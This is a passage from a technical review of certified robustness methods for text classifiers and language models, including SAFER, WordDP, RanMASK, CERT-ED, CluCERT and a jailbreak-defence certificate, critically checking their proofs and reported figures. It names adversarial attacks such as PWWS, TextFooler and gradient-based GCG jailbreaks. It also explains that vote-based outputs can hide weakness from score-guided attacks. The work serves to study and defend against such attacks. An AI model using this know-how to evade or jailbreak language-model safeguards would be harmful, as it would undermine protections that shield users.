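Adding the quadratic term raises the limit because the linear term was already a complete bound. For a given network and a given M, this inequality can therefore never be tighter than the one from 2025, despite the abstract's claim of tighter certified robustness. A quadratic term is useful when the linear term uses the slope at the text itself. At (1, 0) the slopes are only 0.141 and 0.071, which gives a linear term of 0.028 and a total of 0.090, less than a quarter of the original limit. The proof by Bouri and colleagues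 starts from this expansion but loses the advantage by replacing the local slope with the global limit M. Only the experiments can show whether penalising curvature still produces a more robust network.

The penalty also doesn't work for every network. ReLU is made of straight pieces and S4 is linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and there is nothing to penalise. Bouri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and use tanh in their convolutional network.

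### S-GBT's reported gain

According to the abstract, S-GBT improves certified robust accuracy by up to 23.4%. However, the results table lists only clean accuracy and accuracy under three attacks: PWWS, which replaces words greedily, one at a time; GA, which uses a genetic algorithm; and PSO, which searches over combinations of replacements. The 23.4 points are the difference between 90.7% and 67.3% accuracy under PSO on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions on ten topics. Bouri and colleagues never count the texts that their inequality certifies. Bouri and Saoud had already used "certified robust accuracy" for accuracy under PSO, reporting 84.3% on IMDB.

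The two methods' scores under attack also seem to be calculated on different kinds of samples. Bouri and colleagues attack 1,000 texts that the model has already classified correctly, which excludes the texts it gets wrong without an attack. This is why, on Yahoo, the convolutional network trained with S-GBT scores 90.7% under attack but classifies only 63.3% of unattacked texts correctly. Bouri and Saoud describe their sample as 1,000 random test texts and mention no such condition, and their scores under attack are always below their accuracy on unattacked texts. Bouri and colleagues reprint those scores unchanged next to their own.

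The last column of the table converts S-GBT's scores to shares of all texts by multiplying them by the method's clean accuracy. All figures are percentages, and the scores under attack are listed in the order PWWS / GA / PSO.

| Model | Clean, standard | Clean, GBM | Clean, S-GBT | Under attack, GBM | Under attack, S-GBT as reported | Under attack, S-GBT converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 89.7 | 90.2 | 79.4 | 76.3 / 76.6 / 84.3 | 80.3 / 83.0 / 92.3 | 63.8 / 65.9 / 73.3 |
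| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.1 | 89.6 | 88.4 | 76.8 / 77.8 / 84.3 | 86.1 / 85.6 / 92.4 | 76.1 / 75.7 / 81.7 |
| Yahoo, convolutional | 72.6 | 72.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 / 66.1 / 67.3 | 88.6 / 89.0 / 90.7 | 56.1 / 56.3 / 57.4 |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 74.7 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 67.0 / 67.0 / 68.6 | 88.0 / 87.5 / 89.8 | 58.4 / 58.1 / 59.6 |

If the GBM figures do cover all texts, S-GBT is worse in all twelve comparisons. The three differences for the IMDB BiLSTM are small enough to be partly due to chance, but the other nine range from 8.6 to 12.5 points. The comparison can also be limited to correctly classified texts. On Yahoo, about 92.4% of those texts survive PSO with the GBM-trained convolutional network, compared with 90.7% with S-GBT, so S-GBT's reported gain of 23.4 points becomes a loss of about two.

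S-GBT also lowers the convolutional network's clean accuracy by about ten points, from 89.7% to 79.4% on IMDB and from 72.6% to 63.3% on Yahoo. In Bouri and colleagues' own table, a convolutional network trained on interval bounds has 81.7% clean accuracy on IMDB and about 76% under each attack, all higher than S-GBT's converted scores, although they call S-GBT's clean accuracy competitive. Interval training also comes with a working method of certification.

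### A limit per character edit

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses a limit on how fast the output can change to certify individual texts. Its method, LipsLev, measures distance between texts instead of between embeddings. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Unlike a box with a fixed number of positions, this distance allows the length of the text to change.

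Let g be the margin between the predicted class and a rival, and let G be the most that one edit can change it. The prediction then keeps its lead over that rival for at least

⌊g / G⌋ edits,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The smallest such number over all rivals is the certified radius, the distance within which no attack can change the prediction.

To find G, one needs a Lipschitz constant for every layer, but only the input consists of characters. The later layers pass on sequences of vectors, possibly of different lengths. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compare such sequences with the ERP distance, which extends edit distance to vectors. It inserts zero vectors wherever they help to line up the two sequences, adds up the distances between matching vectors, and takes the alignment with the smallest total. A layer's constant limits how much it can stretch this distance:

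- For the embedding layer, it is the length of the longest character embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. An inserted or deleted character contributes its embedding's length, and a replacement contributes the distance between two embeddings.
- For a convolutional layer, it is the sum of the norms of the layer's weight matrices, one for each place in the sliding window. Every input vector passes through all of these places as the window moves along.
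- For ReLU and for the sum over all positions, it is 1.
- For the final layer, it is the norm of the difference between the weight vectors of the two classes.

G is the product of these constants. If the embedding layer has a constant of 2, the convolution 3 and the final layer 0.5, one edit can change the margin by at most 3. A prediction with a margin of 7 is then certified against up to two edits.

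During training, LipsLev divides the output of each weighted layer by that layer's constant. The product of the layers' constants is then at most 1 whatever the weights are, so a margin of 2.6 certifies two edits directly. Scaling up the weights alone cannot increase the margin, because the constants grow in proportion and the division cancels the effect. After training, one can build the divisions into the weights, and a certificate takes a single pass through the network.

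Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried adding G to the loss as a penalty, much as the growth bound methods do with M. On SST2, one setting gave a network with 81.6% clean accuracy, but G was still 8.8 and the method could verify only 0.1% of texts. A penalty ten times stronger raised verified accuracy to 34.1%, but clean accuracy fell to 57.5%, close to the 55.7% from always giving the same answer. Dividing by the constants instead gave 66.6% clean and 7.2% verified accuracy. A penalty can therefore make a network much less sensitive and still leave it too sensitive to certify, so a small growth bound matrix may not be enough for certification either.

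On AG News, a network with one convolutional layer reached 74.80% clean accuracy. LipsLev verified 38.80% of texts at one edit and 13.93% at two. For one edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues could also check every altered version of each text, up to 85,686 for a single text, and found a true robust accuracy of 62.07%. LipsLev therefore failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts, but it took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive check. An adapted version of IBP verified 29.10% on the same network, but on IMDB it did far better than LipsLev, verifying 61.50% of texts at one edit against 31.37%. The adapted IBP was no faster than the exhaustive check and couldn't handle two edits.

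A certificate for two edits covers most typing errors but few synonyms, since changing "great" to "good" takes four edits. It also covers replacing "not" with "now", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one changed character matters less in a long text. Verified AG News texts averaged 259 characters and unverified ones 228. Length doesn't help in this way against an attacker who may replace every word, because a longer text offers more words to replace.

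LipsLev works only for convolutional networks so far, and adding more layers lowered both clean and verified accuracy. Extending it to Transformers is difficult because standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. The cause is again the product of queries and keys, which behaves like x², whose slope keeps growing with x. Tokenizers are another obstacle because a single typing error can change how a word splits into tokens. LipsLev does not bound how far such a change can move the input.

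## Training on random synonym replacements

Self-attention and tokenizers are difficult to handle in proofs that propagate bounds through a network. SAFER, the method of Ye, Gong and Liu, needs only the model's outputs on texts with random synonym replacements, so it also works with BERT and character-level models.

### Replacing every word at random

Besides the attacker's synonym set S(w), SAFER needs a perturbation set P(w) for each word w, the list from which the defender draws replacements. To perturb a text, SAFER draws one word from P(wᵢ) at every position, independently and with equal probability for each word on the list. A random version Z of the text X then has the probability

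Pr(Z) = 1 / (|P(w₁)| × … × |P(wₙ)|)

if each of its words is on the list for its position, and zero otherwise.

The original word is on its own list but gets no special weight. If the list has 100 words, the default maximum, the original survives one draw in 100. A network that has seen only ordinary reviews is poorly prepared for such texts, so SAFER trains it on them. At each step it takes a batch of training texts, replaces their words at random and minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

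average over Z of −log p(y | Z),

where p(y | Z) is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y. The loss has no extra term for robustness. With BERT, Ye, Gong and Liu adjust only the weights of the top layer.

SAFER's training is almost the same as the data augmentation that Jia and colleagues tried, except that it draws new replacements at every step instead of adding four fixed copies of each text. It still covers very few of the possible replacements. SAFER trains for ten passes through IMDB, so the network trains on only ten random versions of a review that may have 10³¹.

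*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (2021) compares random augmentation with ASCC-defense, which searches for harmful mixtures of synonym embeddings during training. Under a genetic attack, random augmentation trailed ASCC-defense by 46.0 points on IMDB but by only 7.8 points on SNLI, where the texts are much shorter.

Training on random replacements looks better when the test replacements are also random. Xu, Feyisetan and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Adversarial Robustness Through Randomized Perturbations*, added four randomly altered copies of each training text, using mechanisms from privacy research that are more likely to pick nearby words. This worked better than interval training on both clean and altered test texts. But the altered test texts came from the same kind of random mechanism, and a random draw is unlikely to hit the worst of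 10³¹ combinations. The result is therefore compatible with augmentation performing poorly under a genetic attack, which searches for errors.

### Deriving the certificate from the vote

Let g(X, c) be the share of random versions of X that the base model labels c. When an attacker changes X to X′, some versions are no longer possible and others become possible. A version that both texts can produce keeps its label, because the base model always gives the same input the same label. g(X, c) and g(X′, c) can therefore differ only because of versions that just one of the texts can produce.

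Suppose "movie" and "film" both have the perturbation set {movie, film, picture}, while "great" has {great, good, fine, terrific} and "good" has {good, great, fine, nice}. The original text "This movie was great" and the altered text "This film was good" then each have twelve random versions, nine of which are shared. If the base model classifies all twelve versions of the original as positive, it also classifies at least nine versions of the altered text as positive, so the positive vote share for the altered text is at least 0.75.

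For the general case, define the overlap of a word as the smallest share of its perturbation set that it has in common with any of its synonyms:

q_w = min |P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)|, over all w′ in S(w).

Synonyms must have perturbation sets of equal size. X and X′ then have the same number N of versions, and each version has probability 1/N. The share of versions that they have in common is the product of the overlaps at the changed positions. In the worst case, the share they don't have in common is

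q_X = 1 − q_w₁ × q_w₂ × … × q_wₙ.

Moving from X to X′ therefore removes at most N·q_X versions and adds the same number of new ones. The share of label c falls the most if every removed version had that label and no new one does. It rises the most in the opposite case. Hence

|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q_X for every label c.

If the attacker can change at most R words, the product includes only the R smallest overlaps. Ye, Gong and Liu let the attacker change every word.

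For a leading label y and a runner-up b, the condition for certifying a vote is then

g(X, y) − g(X, b) > 2q_X.

In the example, suppose the lowest overlap between "great" and any of its synonyms is 0.75. Then q_X is 0.25 and the lead has to exceed 0.5, which a unanimous vote easily achieves.

This derivation does not depend on how the network was trained. The proof comes from counting the votes, and training on random replacements only makes the votes more lopsided.

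SAFER estimates the vote shares from k = 5,000 draws and covers the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random draws is likely to stray from its true value. With C classes and an allowed error probability α, the measured lead must exceed

2q_X + 2·√((ln(1/α) + ln C) / (2k)).

For two classes and α = 0.01, the second term is 0.046.

### Why the vote count cannot prove more

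Ye, Gong and Liu also prove that their bound is tight. For any pair of vote shares at X, there is a base model with exactly those shares for which the attack lowers the leader's share by the full q_X and raises the runner-up's by the same amount, unless a share reaches 0 or 1 first.

One such model labels eight of the twelve versions of "This movie was great" positive: the three that only the original text can produce and five of the nine that "This film was good" can also produce. It labels the other four shared versions negative, along with the three that only "This film was good" can produce. The majority vote is then positive for the original text, by eight to four, and negative for the altered text, by seven to five. The vote on the original text does not rule out this model, so no valid method could certify the text from that vote alone.

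Real networks are unlikely to distribute their errors this unfavorably, so many texts without a certificate are probably safe. Proving it would take more information about the network. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion for random masking, in which the defender hides words instead of replacing them. They note that the two proofs have the same structure, because a random version is either equally likely under both texts or impossible under one of them. They add that stronger certificates are still possible if the proof uses more than a single vote share.

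### Small differences multiply

With two classes, the condition for a certificate becomes

g(X, y) > ½ + q_X.

Suppose ten words of a review each have an overlap of 98% and no other word has synonyms. The product is 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, so q_X is about 0.18 and the leading label needs a vote share above about 0.68, which a well-trained model can often reach.

Longer texts are much harder to certify. If the overlap is 99%, a review with 68 such words needs more than 99.5% of the votes. With 69 words, the product drops below one half and the required share rises above 100%, so no vote can certify the review. The allowance for sampling error lowers the practical limit to 64 words. IMDB reviews can be hundreds of words long. A single replaceable word can also prevent a certificate, since an overlap of zero at one position makes q_X equal to 1.

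### Linking synonyms of synonyms

SAFER avoids most of this loss by giving synonyms the same perturbation set wherever it can. It first links words into chains. If "great" is a synonym of "good" and "good" is a synonym of "decent", all three belong to one chain, even if "great" and "decent" are not synonyms. When a chain has at most 100 words, each member gets the whole chain as its perturbation set. An attacker who swaps a word for a synonym stays inside the chain, so the overlap is 1, and a text can contain any number of such words without increasing q_X.

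If every replaceable word in a text is of this kind, the original and all its altered versions produce the same random texts with the same probabilities. The smoothed model therefore gives them all the same prediction, and any majority is enough. Allowing for sampling error, the leading label needs about 52.3% of the 5,000 votes.

If a chain has more than 100 members, SAFER takes only the 100 closest to the word by cosine similarity. Two synonyms then have similar but not identical lists, so the overlap falls below 1. Ye, Gong and Liu tried five limits, and 100 gave the best certified accuracy.

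The drawback of chaining is that it makes words with different meanings interchangeable. A smoothed model cannot distinguish between two words that share a perturbation set, and a long enough chain connects words that are not synonyms. When Jia and colleagues linked their own substitution lists in this way, one group contained 19,122 words, including both "good" and "bad". Another 24,389 words had no substitutes, and the remaining 6,489, about 13% of the vocabulary, were in smaller chains.

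SAFER uses different synonym lists, so its chains have different sizes. Its 100-word limit also prevents it from replacing every occurrence of "good" with a random draw from a chain of thousands of words. But for the words in such a chain, the limit brings back the imperfect overlaps that chaining is meant to remove. With the lists of Jia and colleagues, those words include some of the most informative ones in a film review.

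*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* compares ASCC-defense with a defence that groups synonyms together, which gives an idea of how much accuracy full grouping loses. On IMDB, the grouping defence had 71.3% accuracy both with and without an attack, while ASCC-defense had 82.5% clean accuracy and 79.0% under attack, though without a certificate. If grouping were taken to its limit, the whole vocabulary would be in one perturbation set, every overlap would be 1, and every text would get the same votes regardless of its content. Relatedly, Chen and colleagues observe that uniform replacement from the whole vocabulary would usually destroy a sentence's meaning.

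### Results on IMDB and Amazon

Ye, Gong and Liu tested SAFER on 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon product reviews, which have five possible labels. They also retrained the two interval methods from 2019 with the same synonym sets. The figures are certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | Network | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training, Jia and colleagues | convolutional | 79.74 | 14.00 |
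| Interval training, Huang and colleagues | convolutional | 78.74 | 12.36 |
| SAFER | convolutional | 81.16 | 24.92 |
| SAFER | character-level convolutional | 82.03 | – |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35 | – |

On the same kind of convolutional network, SAFER beats interval training on IMDB by 1.4 points, or about 18 of 1,250 reviews, which could be due to chance. The last row matters more, because interval methods could not certify BERT at all. A certificate requires q_X below one half, so the product of the overlaps must have been above one half in at least 87.35% of the test reviews. Chaining therefore kept the overlaps high enough for most long reviews, at least with this synonym table.

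The Amazon result is clearly better than interval training, but still low. A model that gives every review the same label is perfectly robust, and if the five labels are equally common, its certified accuracy is 20%. That is higher than both interval methods and only about five points below SAFER.

Ye, Yin and colleagues later reran SAFER with BERT on IMDB and got a certified accuracy of 85.36%. Adding a loss term raised it to 89.04%. Wang, Jin and colleagues use a similar vote for large language models but replace only a random selection of the words.

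### A certificate from differential privacy

SAFER limits the difference between a vote share before and after word substitutions, while WordDP limits the ratio. In *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021) take this limit from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing any person's record. A randomised procedure meets the standard if changing one record changes the probability of every outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. WordDP treats the text as the database and its words as the records. It aims to make the outcome reveal little about which synonym the author or attacker chose, not to protect training data.

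Let s_c(X) be the average score that the base model gives class c over random versions of X. If the standard holds, an attack can at worst divide the score of the correct class y by e^ε and multiply a rival's score by e^ε. The prediction therefore cannot change if

s_y(X) > e^(2ε) · s_c(X) for every rival class c.

With two classes whose scores sum to 1, the correct class needs an average score above 0.73 at ε = 0.5, above 0.88 at ε = 1 and above 0.95 at ε = 1.5. This fits the experiments, in which almost no IMDB text received a certificate once ε reached about 1.5.

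To meet the standard, WordDP chooses versions with the exponential mechanism, a common tool in differential privacy. It prefers versions that hardly change the base model's scores. If f(Z) is the list of scores for version Z, the version's utility and its weight in the draw are

u(Z) = exp(−‖f(Z) − f(X)‖₁) and weight(Z) = exp(ε·u(Z) / (2Δ)).

Wang and colleagues take the distance between the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so the utility lies between 1/e and 1 and can change by at most Δ = 1 − 1/e. Replacing X with X′ then changes each weight, and therefore the sum of the weights, by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). A version's probability is its weight divided by this sum, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

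Calculating these probabilities exactly would require running the model on every possible version. WordDP instead draws k versions with equal probability and weights their scores afterwards, so it runs the model k + 1 times, including once on the original text. Training is similar to SAFER's. The network first trains normally for several passes through the data, then trains on one random version of each text at a time.

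### How far the WordDP proof reaches

The argument with the factor e^ε works only if X and X′ have the same set of possible versions. If X′ can produce a version that X cannot, the probability of that version rises from zero to a positive number, and no factor can bound the increase. Wang and colleagues assume that all synonyms of a word share one synonym set, which makes the two sets of versions equal if versions may differ from the text at every position. In that case, however, SAFER's overlap is 1 and a simple majority is enough, while WordDP's condition is stricter for every ε above zero.

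In WordDP's experiments, a random version of a text may differ from it in at most L words, with L as high as 40. When L is 40, an attacked text can differ from the original in 40 words, and one of its versions can differ in another 40. The original cannot produce that version, so the proof has a gap. The condition for a certificate also contains no term for the number of substitutions, whereas SAFER's q_X grows with every imperfect overlap. On AG News, certified accuracy mostly rose as L increased. A larger L changes the random versions over which the model averages, as well as the number of substitutions the guarantee must cover. With a fixed model the rise would be odd, because a guarantee against 40 substitutions includes one against 20.

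Wang and colleagues tested WordDP on a small LSTM with 88.4% clean accuracy on IMDB and 91.8% on AG News. They attacked it with PWWS and measured accuracy on the attacked versions of certified texts, which at the best settings was 97.2% on IMDB and 71.9% on AG News. They also report that clean accuracy with WordDP was close to 100%, so a valid certificate should have kept accuracy on these attacked texts close to 100% too. On AG News, more than a quarter of them were misclassified. The gap in the proof may be responsible, but PWWS may also have used words outside the defender's lists, because it takes its substitutes from WordNet, a lexical database.

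A clean accuracy near 100% is well above what the LSTM achieves on its own, which suggests that the test set contained only texts the network already classified correctly. If so, WordDP's certified accuracy isn't comparable with SAFER's 87.35%. WordDP's 97.2% on IMDB also isn't comparable with the 72.2% listed for interval training or the 82.3% for DNE, a defence that trains on random mixtures of synonym embeddings. The WordDP figure leaves out every text without a certificate, while the other two are ordinary accuracy under attack. On AG News, interval training (82.3%) and DNE (90.9%) both scored higher than WordDP.

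In these tests, WordDP took 6.25 seconds per IMDB review and SAFER took 230.35. Wang and colleagues attribute SAFER's slowness to the time spent comparing perturbation sets. But an overlap depends only on the word and its synonyms, so a defender could calculate it once for the whole vocabulary and look it up afterwards. Ye, Yin and colleagues could not include WordDP in their 2023 comparison because its code was unavailable, and they used SAFER as the baseline for training on replaced words.

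## Random masking and deletion, from small classifiers to large language models

SAFER's certificate covers only substitutions from the defender's synonym lists, so it doesn't cover an attacker who uses a longer list or misspells a word. Random masking doesn't need a list. The defender hides most of the words at random, and the certificate holds for any replacement words as long as the attacker changes no more than a certain number of them.

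### Hiding the changed words

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced RanMASK, which keeps k of a text's h words, chosen at random, and replaces the others with a mask symbol. The smoothed model takes a vote over the predictions for many such masked copies.

Suppose an attacker has changed d words. If a mask hides all of them, the original and the altered text look the same after masking, and the base model gives both the same label. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a. There are C(h, k) possible choices of visible words, and C(h − d, k) of them avoid every changed word. The share of masks that show at least one changed word is therefore

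Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k).

As in SAFER's proof, only these versions can change their label, so Δ takes the place of q_X. A leading label with vote share p keeps its majority whenever

p − Δ > ½.

Δ depends only on the three numbers h, k and d, so there are no overlaps to compute.

The ten-word headline "Striker scores twice as United win cup final in Madrid" has 45 possible masks that leave two words visible. If an attacker changes one word, 36 of these masks hide it. If the attacker changes two words, 28 masks hide both, and if the attacker changes three, 21 hide them all. When the classifier labels all 45 masked copies "sports", at least 28 keep that label after any two changes, which is still a majority. Three changes could leave only 21, so the certificate covers at most two changed words. If the classifier labels only 40 copies "sports", two changes can remove 17 of those votes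 and leave 23, the smallest majority. With 39 votes, two changes could leave 22, which is too few to certify.

The number of visible words limits how many word changes can be certified for any model. In a 40-word text with 90% of the words masked, six changed words all stay hidden in 50.7% of the masks, and seven in only 44.8%, so even a unanimous vote can certify at most six changes.

### Why the reported radii are too large

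Zeng and colleagues use a looser condition, p − βΔ > ½, where β is the leading label's share of the votes among masks that leave a changed word visible. The label can lose only those votes, so the inequality is correct if β is computed for the positions that the attacker changes. They instead average β over random positions, find that the result is very close to p, and use p in its place.

An attacker can choose which words to change, so the looser condition can certify a text that an attack can still break. Suppose 37 of the headline's 45 masks vote for "sports", and the other eight all hide both "Striker" and "cup". For two changed words, the looser condition gives 0.82 − 0.82 × 0.38 = 0.51, so the headline receives a certificate. But replacing "Striker" and "cup" can flip the votes of all 17 masks that show either word, which leaves "sports" with 20 of 45 votes. This case is realistic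 because a model is most likely to go wrong when the most informative words are hidden, and an attacker would change those same words. On a 40-word text with 90% masking, the strict condition requires 92.7% of the votes to certify five changed words, while the looser one requires 87.3%. A text that just meets the looser condition for five words still meets the strict one for four.

A second problem with the headline result is that it may be one word too high. Zeng and colleagues report that more than half of AG News texts are certified against any five changed words, and more than half of SST2 texts against any two. Their printed procedure raises d until the condition fails, then returns the failing value instead of the last one that passed. Their results suggest that the code did the same. With 40% of the words masked, they list a median of one certified word on AG News, but a changed word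 would be visible in 60% of the masks and could bring a unanimous vote down to 40%, less than a majority. If every median is one too high, the true figures are four words on AG News and one on SST2.

### Training on masked texts

A model has to be trained to work with only four words out of forty visible. RanMASK trains its model the way SAFER does, but with random masks in place of random synonyms. Zeng and colleagues used RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Both models were pretrained to predict masked words, so their training inputs already included the mask symbol.

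These are the clean accuracies and the medians as reported, on 1,000 test texts per dataset:

| Words masked | AG News, accuracy | AG News, median | SST2, accuracy | SST2, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |

Masking works when different parts of a text give the same evidence for its label. On AG News, a trained network can usually recognise the topic from a tenth of the words. On SST2, training fails when 90% of the words are masked, because the sentiment often depends on one or two words and the mask almost always hides them.

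Zeng and colleagues also found that voting can make a defence look stronger than it is. Attacks such as TextFooler use the model's scores to find changes that lower them. If a smoothed model reports vote shares and nearly all the votes agree, a small change doesn't alter the shares, so the attack has nothing to guide its search. On AG News, SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 78.6% with votes but only 26.1% with averaged scores. The same switch lowered RanMASK's accuracy from 68.6% to 13.2% with 5% masking, but only from 51.9% to 47.3% with 90% masking. Zeng and colleagues recommend testing defences with averaged scores.

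### Deleting words instead

RanMASK's certificate does not cover even a single inserted word, because its proof compares two texts of the same length, position by position. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) solves this by deleting words instead of masking them. It deletes each word independently with probability p_del, and the base model classifies the remaining text. Deletion leaves no gaps, so texts of different lengths can produce the same shortened text.

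Take p_del = 0.9 and a leading label with 98% of the votes. The three kinds of edit then have different effects:

- A replaced word disappears with probability 0.9, and the shortened texts are then the same as before. The leader can lose at most 10 points and keeps 88%.
- An inserted word also disappears with probability 0.9. The leader keeps at least 0.9 × 98%, or 88.2%.
- A word that the attacker deletes would have disappeared anyway in 90% of the versions. The leader keeps at least (0.98 − 0.1)/0.9, or 97.8%.

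Replacement does the most damage, so a bound for r replacements also covers r edits of any kind. All r replaced words disappear with probability p_del^r. If the leader has share p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the certificate holds when

p₁ − p₂ > 2(1 − p_del^r),

and the certified radius is the largest whole number r that satisfies this, apart from exact ties. At p_del = 0.9, a vote of 98% against 2% certifies six edits, and so does a unanimous one.

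Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa on randomly shortened texts and compared it with RanMASK on five datasets. The datasets were AG News, IMDB, a spam filter's test set (SpamAssassin), and two collections of unreliable news (LUN and SatNews). The best deletion or masking rate for each dataset was between 80% and 95%. Accuracy is in percent, and the radius is the median, in words.

| Dataset | Average length | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, RanMASK | Accuracy, CERT-ED | Radius, RanMASK | Radius, CERT-ED |
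|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.84 | 93.91 | 93.33 | 2 | 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.47 | 86.87 | 88.26 | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.02 | 97.65 | 97.81 | 6 | 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16 | 97.91 | 98.28 | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.22 | 90.10 | 92.07 | 7 | 8 |

CERT-ED's radii are almost the same as RanMASK's, but they cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements. On SatNews, at equal accuracy, CERT-ED's certified region contains up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts. CERT-ED is also about three times as fast, because shortened texts take less time to process. In this comparison, RanMASK's radius on AG News was two at 80% masking. Zeng and colleagues reported three at the same masking rate, and the difference fits the suspected counting error.

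Against actual attacks, CERT-ED was more accurate than RanMASK in 38 of 50 settings. Its advantage was less consistent against attacks that insert or delete words, although of the two methods, only CERT-ED certifies against them. LipsLev also covers insertions, deletions and substitutions, but it counts edits to characters instead of words.

The radius of six on SpamAssassin and LUN is the ceiling for a 90% deletion rate. Certifying more edits requires deleting more words, which long texts tolerate better than short ones. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with length:

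deletion rate = max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

where n is the number of words, p_min is a minimum rate and k is roughly how many words should remain. With p_min = 0.9 and k = 20, a text of 200 words loses 90% of them on average and one of 400 words loses 95%. At 95%, a unanimous vote can certify up to 13 replacements.

The proof is harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. AdaptDel checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a given total and bounds the worst vote for each. Compared with CERT-ED and RanMASK, it raised the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. The largest gains were on long texts.

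### Filling in the gaps before the vote

RanMASK, CERT-ED and AdaptDel all fine-tune the base model. Fine-tuning a large language model takes a lot of compute, and outsiders can't do it if the developer doesn't release the weights. But without fine-tuning, these models classify masked texts poorly, which divides the votes and shrinks the certified radius.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, proposed having the model repair the masked text before classifying it. Without any training, the model fills in the missing words using a prompt with a few examples, then classifies the completed sentence using a second prompt. RanMASK's proof still applies because the model fills the gaps without seeing the hidden words, so the two steps together can be treated as the base model.

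In *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) have the model fill in the masked text at masking rates up to 60%. Above that rate, too little text remains for a good guess, and removing the mask symbols works better.

Both teams report results for Alpaca, an early open language model. On SST2, self-denoising had 90.0% clean accuracy, compared with 84.0% for RanMASK without fine-tuning and 89.0% for Alpaca alone. Under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, their accuracies were 64.5%, 52.5% and 52.0%. When an attacker could change 5% of the words, self-denoising's certified accuracy was higher than RanMASK's by 11.5% on SST2 and 26.3% on AG News, probably in relative terms. Zhang and colleagues note that the image-classification method behind RanMASK safely sets β to 1, but they adopt Zeng and colleagues' certification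 procedure. Their radii may therefore share its errors, though the comparison with RanMASK should still be fair. The main drawback of self-denoising is time, since every vote takes two calls to the language model.

### CluCERT

CluCERT, which Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, aims to make denoising cheaper and the radii larger. It also wraps a finished model without training it, and works in four steps:

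1. Several prompts ask a language model which words matter most, and CluCERT keeps only a fixed number of the highest-ranked ones.
2. It selects random positions in the shortened text and replaces the words there with synonyms. These come from WordNet, nearby embeddings and specialised word lists, so this step needs no language model.
3. It converts the altered texts to vectors, groups similar ones into clusters and discards all but the largest cluster.
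4. The language model labels the remaining texts, and CluCERT computes a radius from the votes with a version of RanMASK's bound.

Wang and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5, which they could access only through its public interface. They used 2,000 examples each from SST2, AG News and GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Both competing methods received the same shortened texts. The figures are average radii, in words.

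| Method | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without clustering | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Most of CluCERT's gain over self-denoising comes from the synonym step, and clustering adds about a tenth of a word. CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising at processing 1,000 altered versions of a text. It still needs up to 1,000 calls to the language model per text, or up to six million for the three test sets.

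These radii are unproven for three reasons. RanMASK's argument requires that hiding a changed word removes every trace of it, but CluCERT replaces the hidden word with a synonym. If the attacker has changed "great" to "terrible", the replacement might be "awful" instead of "good", so the two texts still differ. Clustering also weakens the argument, because the bound Δ limits how far votes can move among all random versions, while CluCERT counts only a selected part of them. If the largest cluster contains half the versions, the affected ones can make up twice as large a share of it. Finally, CluCERT replaces an unknown worst-case factor with the vote share, much as RanMASK does with β.

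Finally, the radius applies to the shortened text. Changing one word in the original review could alter the ranking and so change several of the words CluCERT keeps. The table is better read as a measure of how stable GPT-3.5's answers are under random synonym changes.

### Certificates from 2026

Fine-tuning is still possible for models with open weights. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains Llama-3-8B to decide whether to refuse a request when it can see only some of the words. The method hides tokens by blocking attention to them, so the other tokens keep their original positions. The system prompt always stays visible. In the paper's tests, the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses gradients to find harmful prompts, fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

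They also report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens when 70% of the prompt stays visible, but their proof doesn't support it. If ρ is the share of masks that hide every changed token, the proof requires a lead of more than 2 − 2ρ, while the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ. With 70% visible, a single changed token is hidden in only 30% of the masks, so the required lead is 1.4, but no lead can exceed 1. The correct condition allows a radius of about six tokens when only 10% of the prompt is visible, but the model then scores 34.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 67.9% when 70% is visible.

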